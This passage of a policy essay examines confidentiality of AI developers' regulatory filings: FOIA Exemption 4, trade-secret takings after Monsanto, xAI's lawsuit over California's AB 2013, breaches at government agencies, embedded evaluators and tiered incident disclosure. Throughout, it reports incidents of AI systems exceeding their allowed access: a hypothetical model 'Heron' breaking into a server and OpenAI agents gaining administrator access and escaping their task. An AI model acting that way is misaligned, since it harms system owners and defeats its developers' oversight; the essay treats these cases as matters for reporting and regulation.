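| Detailed training methods | Low for most purposes | Very high: could save a rival months of work |
| Model weights | Moderate: testers can usually use the model on the company's servers | Highest, and nobody can undo it |

Officials could ask for the first four routinely and leave the last four with the company, to inspect when there is a reason. Training methods are harder to classify, because a method can itself be dangerous. If a developer starts training models in a way that makes their written reasoning unreliable, officials should know that it does this and what its tests showed. That is much less than an engineer would need to copy the method.

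Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, makes a similar distinction about training data. A company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the particular rule that makes its filtering good. Courts are also more willing to treat a specific recipe as a trade secret than a general description.

### Whether a newspaper could get the file

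Suppose Heron's developer sends CAISI a report that describes a new training method, hacking test results and the break-in of 12 July. A newspaper requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. CAISI must release the report unless an exemption applies.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency got from someone else and that is privileged or confidential. Hattingh summarizes a trade secret as information that a company has actually kept secret and that gives it an advantage because it is secret. The *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* notes that some courts use a narrower definition in FOIA cases. A detailed method for training Heron would probably meet both definitions.

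The outcome for the hacking results and the break-in depends on what "confidential" means. The older test, from a 1974 case, was whether release would cause "substantial competitive harm", according to Midpage's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus*. The developer would have struggled to show such harm for the break-in, because knowing about it would be of little use to competitors.

The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarises the ruling, under which such information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing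 Institute* notes that the decision overturned more than forty years of precedent.

The Court did not decide whether a government assurance of confidentiality is essential. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019) reports that the Justice Department does not currently consider one necessary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* starts with whether the company customarily keeps the information private. If it does, and the government gave an assurance, the information counts as confidential. Without an assurance, the agency considers whether it had indicated that it would publish the information.

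CAISI could therefore probably withhold all three parts of the report, including the account of the break-in, even if the developer kept the break-in private only out of embarrassment. Since 2016, however, agencies have been allowed to withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, and courts have disagreed about how much this adds to Exemption 4's own requirements.

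FOIA's exemptions mostly let an agency withhold a record without forbidding its release, but the Trade Secrets Act does forbid federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. An employee who does so can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. If CAISI decided to release the report anyway, the developer could ask a court to stop it. For companies, the act leaves a large gap because it punishes only disclosures that the law does not authorise. If Congress passed a statute telling CAISI to publish incident reports, an employee who published them would commit no crime.

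### When publication takes property

A developer whose secrets the government had lawfully published could still seek compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had to give health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It objected when the agency used the data to assess other companies' products and proposed to disclose some of it. The outcome depended on what protection the law provided when Monsanto filed each set of data.

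| When Monsanto filed | What the law offered | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Confidentiality only within stated limits | No |

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Monsanto could not reasonably have expected more secrecy in the last period than the amended statute offered, because the company knew the terms and filed anyway in order to sell pesticides. Boyd, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, reads the ruling on the middle period as requiring compensation when the government appropriates data after explicitly assuring the company of secrecy. The Trade Secrets Act did not count as such an assurance, so Monsanto had no claim for its earliest filings.

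A law on frontier models should therefore state from the start what officials may publish and when. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 under which test results become public a year after a model's release. A developer that files results in 2028 has a weak claim when they are published in 2029. If the law had guaranteed permanent secrecy and Congress ended that guarantee in 2030, the developer would have a much stronger claim for everything it filed before the change. Hattingh similarly argues that companies across the industry have few settled expectations of secrecy while AI rules are new, but that these expectations grow stronger the longer legislators leave the law unchanged.

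Monsanto's case fits some AI filings better than others. Monsanto got permission to sell its product in return for its data. A developer that reports on a model it sells in California similarly gets access to the market. A developer that reports on a model it never sells gets nothing obvious in return, so it could argue that the government had taken its secrets. The government would therefore be on weaker legal ground publishing reports on internal use than publishing reports on products.

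Companies sometimes win these cases. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. But the Oregon drug manufacturers lost when they argued that any publication of their trade secrets would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit noted that the damage would vary from one secret to another, and that the manufacturers had attacked the whole law before the state had published any of them. Judge Carlos Bea, who disagreed with his colleagues about free speech, joined them on this point because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained an exception for the public interest.

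### Forced speech and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that make them speak. If a law forces a company to state an opinion on a political question, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and few laws pass this test. For commercial speech, which usually means speech about a product or a sale, the government needs only a substantial interest and a reasonable fit. Courts can be more lenient still when a law requires a company to disclose only plain, uncontroversial facts.

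xAI is testing these limits in a case about training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their data on twelve topics, such as the sources, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data include personal information. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets, and maintained that full compliance would.

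On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives his reasons. He found xAI's property claim too abstract because the company had said that differences between datasets matter to competition, but not that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. On speech, he thought the summaries were probably commercial, since they help people choose between AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI had not shown that it was likely to win under that standard, though the record was still too thin to settle whether California was asking for more than it needed. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which is less than the likelihood it needed.

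xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the law remains in force. xAI has therefore lost the first round of a case that could still go either way.

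xAI's claim to secrecy has some force. A company can build a valuable collection out of items that are each public, and xAI told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to gather. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries, and California argues that xAI has never identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign group's page on the case, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret.

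A broad ruling in the appeal could nullify AI disclosure laws besides the one on training data, according to legal experts interviewed for Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. LawAI sees xAI's speech argument as a possible threat to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The property argument is less of a threat to those two laws because they let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

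Free speech protections also limit the secrecy a government can impose. If officials read a developer's filing and ordered its researchers not to publish a discovery, a court would probably treat the order as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect that the government could defend such a ban only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. This problem does not arise if a developer agrees to withhold a dangerous result, as Szilard's colleagues did.

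### If only the government hears

Confidential reporting removes most of the property problem, because a secret that only officials know can keep its commercial value, whereas publication destroys it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who partly dissented in Monsanto's case, thought publishing the company's oldest data would be a taking, but wanted a lower court to look further into what Monsanto had expected before deciding whether the agency's internal use of the data was also a taking. Hattingh suggests that disclosing xAI's data to regulators could satisfy some of the public's interest in it without revealing it to competitors. A developer could still lose something if officials used its method to help a rival, or if someone stole the method from the officials.

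Keeping reports confidential does not necessarily remove First Amendment objections to requiring them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses write reports on how their products might harm children. The state argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the reports were confidential. The court disagreed and applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give opinions on a controversial subject.

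In the Oregon case the following year, the same court explained why most reports to government are different. Companies file tax returns, report accidents with medical devices and disclose executive pay to the securities regulator, and nobody thinks each of these duties needs an elaborate constitutional defence. The court favoured reserving strict scrutiny for reports that force a company to take a political or ideological position, but it didn't have to settle the question because it treated the drug reports as commercial speech and upheld the law under the middle standard. Bea dissented, arguing that a company's explanation of its pricing strategy is not commercial speech.

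Under that approach, a developer would have trouble challenging a duty to report how many software flaws Heron found in a test. It might have more success challenging a duty to say whether Heron endangers democracy or children's well-being. Duties to assess catastrophic risk fall between the two, because they require a judgement, but one about what a product can physically do. Legislators who want a reporting law to survive should ask for measurements and events first, and put requests for opinions in separate clauses that a court could strike out while leaving the rest of the law in place.

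The Supreme Court may change all of this. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government for its views on whether to hear the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, explains that the Court does this for about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it gets each term, which suggests that it is considering the case seriously. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the petition's two questions are whether the middle standard is right for reports to government and whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever expect their trade secrets to stay secret. xAI filed a brief supporting the petition. AI developers have an interest in the second question because almost every current proposal would regulate their industry more heavily, though it is not yet highly regulated.

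### Break-ins at government agencies

Legal protection does little to keep hackers out of the information companies file with the government. In January 2024 hackers got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a database run by the cybersecurity agency CISA. Chemical plants had used it to report which dangerous chemicals they held, where they were vulnerable and how they guarded their sites. The hackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti remote-access equipment and had access for several days. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but in June it warned the plants that the hackers might have seen the files.

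The case closely resembles what AI developers fear. The law required the plants to file their security plans, and the agency that was breached advises other organisations on cybersecurity. CISA lost the power to demand the files when the chemical programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023, but it still held them six months later.

Other agencies have lost information that thieves could use more directly. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and stole companies' unpublished results. Traders made more than $4 million from them, according to charges the commission brought in 2019. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had read staff emails with highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan and BNY then cut back on what they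 sent the agency electronically. A breach can therefore reduce what a regulator learns for some time, even from companies legally required to cooperate.

These cases show that breaches happen, but not how likely one is in any given year. Companies lose files too, and OpenAI's own agents gained administrator-level access to part of its systems in July 2026. The relevant risk is therefore the amount that a government copy adds. If a developer had a 5 per cent chance of losing a document each year and an agency had a 2 per cent chance, filing it would raise the total from 5 to about 7 per cent. That increase would matter little for a summary of test results but a great deal for model weights, which officials rarely need to hold.

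### Keeping less in government files

The simplest precaution is to file less. A developer could send a summary of a long report together with a cryptographic fingerprint of the full text, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a word. A thief could not reconstruct the report from the fingerprint. If officials later have doubts, they can demand the full report and use the fingerprint to check that it is the version the developer had at the time of filing. This would catch a company that rewrote its records after an accident, but not one whose records were wrong from the start.

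Officials can read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices and take away only notes. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and chemicals, outlines a strict system for AI developers. It includes in-person inspections, government attempts to break in, quarterly risk reports and a security plan that developers submit for approval. The security plan is the kind of document the chemical plants had filed, so it would be a good candidate for reading on site. However, officials who read on site cannot easily compare two companies' plans, and the company can see which pages interested them.

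Deleting old files matters because the risk of a breach accumulates. If an office has a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, a file it keeps for ten years has about an 18 per cent chance of being exposed. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to delete data they no longer need. An old training plan is worth little to a thief, but a record of old weaknesses can still be useful because some are never repaired. Officials also need some history to see whether a company is improving, so keeping the test scores and deleting the logs might be a reasonable compromise.

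Dividing the files among agencies protects them less than it seems to. Suppose four agencies each hold a quarter of the material and each has a 2 per cent chance of a breach in a year. The chance that at least one is breached is about 8 per cent, and the average loss is the same as if one office with a 2 per cent risk held everything. Separation still makes sense for pieces that are more dangerous together, such as the location of a company's weights and the layout of its defences. But it also makes it harder for officials to connect facts, such as Hugging Face's complaint and OpenAI's escaped agents.

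Harsher penalties would deter employees who might sell a filing or pass it to a friend in the industry. They would not deter a foreign intelligence service, and if they covered honest mistakes, officials might become afraid to warn a hospital about a risk. Barring employees from working for a developer for a year or two after they read its rivals' filings might protect trade secrets better than a longer prison sentence, but it would make technical staff harder to hire.

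### Bank examiners and embedded evaluators

Bank supervision combines several of these precautions. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on the premises for long periods, reading loan files and internal reports and questioning managers. They give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, which the bank may not publish. Since 2006, banks have been able to show examiners their lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue them. A similar rule for AI developers would partly address their fear that what they tell officials will be used as evidence in court.

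Two developers have begun similar arrangements with private evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like its own employees', and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. The following month, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

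This keeps most documents inside the company, where a breach of a government database cannot expose them. It also puts technically skilled people close to the work, where they might have noticed OpenAI's staff dismissing the June alert. METR's six staff at Anthropic seem to have better terms than METR accepted for its investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

Outside evaluators only partly resemble bank examiners, who work for the government, have a legal right to enter, and report to an agency that can order a bank to change. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and neither company's announcement gives officials a right to read what the evaluators find. A law could guarantee access, limit redaction, and require evaluators to tell a regulator about serious dangers at once. Governments could then learn from the evaluators without holding the files. But the evaluators would also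 become targets, since a small non-profit with employee-like access to several developers may be easier to break into than any of those developers.

### What confidentiality hides

The opposite complaint is that companies and regulators already keep too much from the public. The best evidence for this comes from banking. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Such findings are confidential, so depositors and investors did not know about them, and no outsider could question why supervisors were acting too slowly.

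The argument for keeping a bank's problems secret is that publishing them can cause the run on deposits that supervisors want to prevent. That argument is weaker for AI developers. If the public learned that Heron had broken into a server, its developer might lose some customers, but the publicity would not make Heron more dangerous once the developer had fixed the weakness that allowed the break-in.

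Public scrutiny also catches things that officials would not think to look for. Hattingh compares training data to an ingredient that scientists find to be toxic only after people have been able to study it. In the xAI case, AI researchers told the appeals court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means that test questions were in the training data, which inflates the model's scores and would also mislead officials who relied on them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that the companies building AI systems should not also decide what the public learns about them.

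Giving officials the power to publish does not help if they never use it. Oregon may publish a drug company's trade secret when the public interest requires it, but in more than five years and after thousands of trade secret claims, it had not done so. Its lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have been part of the reason. An agency will usually withhold information if publishing it could lead to a claim for compensation and withholding it carries no penalty.

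### A different level of detail for each reader

Most of these conflicts are about how much detail to give. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for transparent, tiered disclosure alongside independent evaluation. For Heron's break-in, that could mean six accounts with different levels of detail.

| Reader | What they would receive | When |
|---|---|---|
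| Owner of the server | What Heron reached and how, so that the owner can repair it | At once |
| Cybersecurity agency | The technical route, in case others are exposed | Within two days |
| Embedded evaluators | Everything, including the logs, on the developer's premises | The same week |
| Regulator | A full account of causes and response, without working attack code | By 27 July |
| Other developers | How the model got out of its task, without the company's name | August |
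| The public | What happened, who was harmed, which company, and what it changed | By 10 October |

The server's owner receives its version first because it has the most urgent need and, in the Hugging Face case, was the last to learn who had attacked it. The public version comes out 90 days after the event, which should be long enough to repair most faults. The regulator will have read the full account, so it can check that the public version is honest. Shorter versions may omit information, but their conclusions should not be more reassuring than the evidence in the longer versions supports.

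Filed information should become public automatically on a set date. To delay publication, the developer should have to name the competitor or attacker who would benefit from it, say when the danger will pass, and get the regulator's written agreement. Under Oregon's rule, by comparison, information a company marks as a trade secret stays hidden until an official decides to act.
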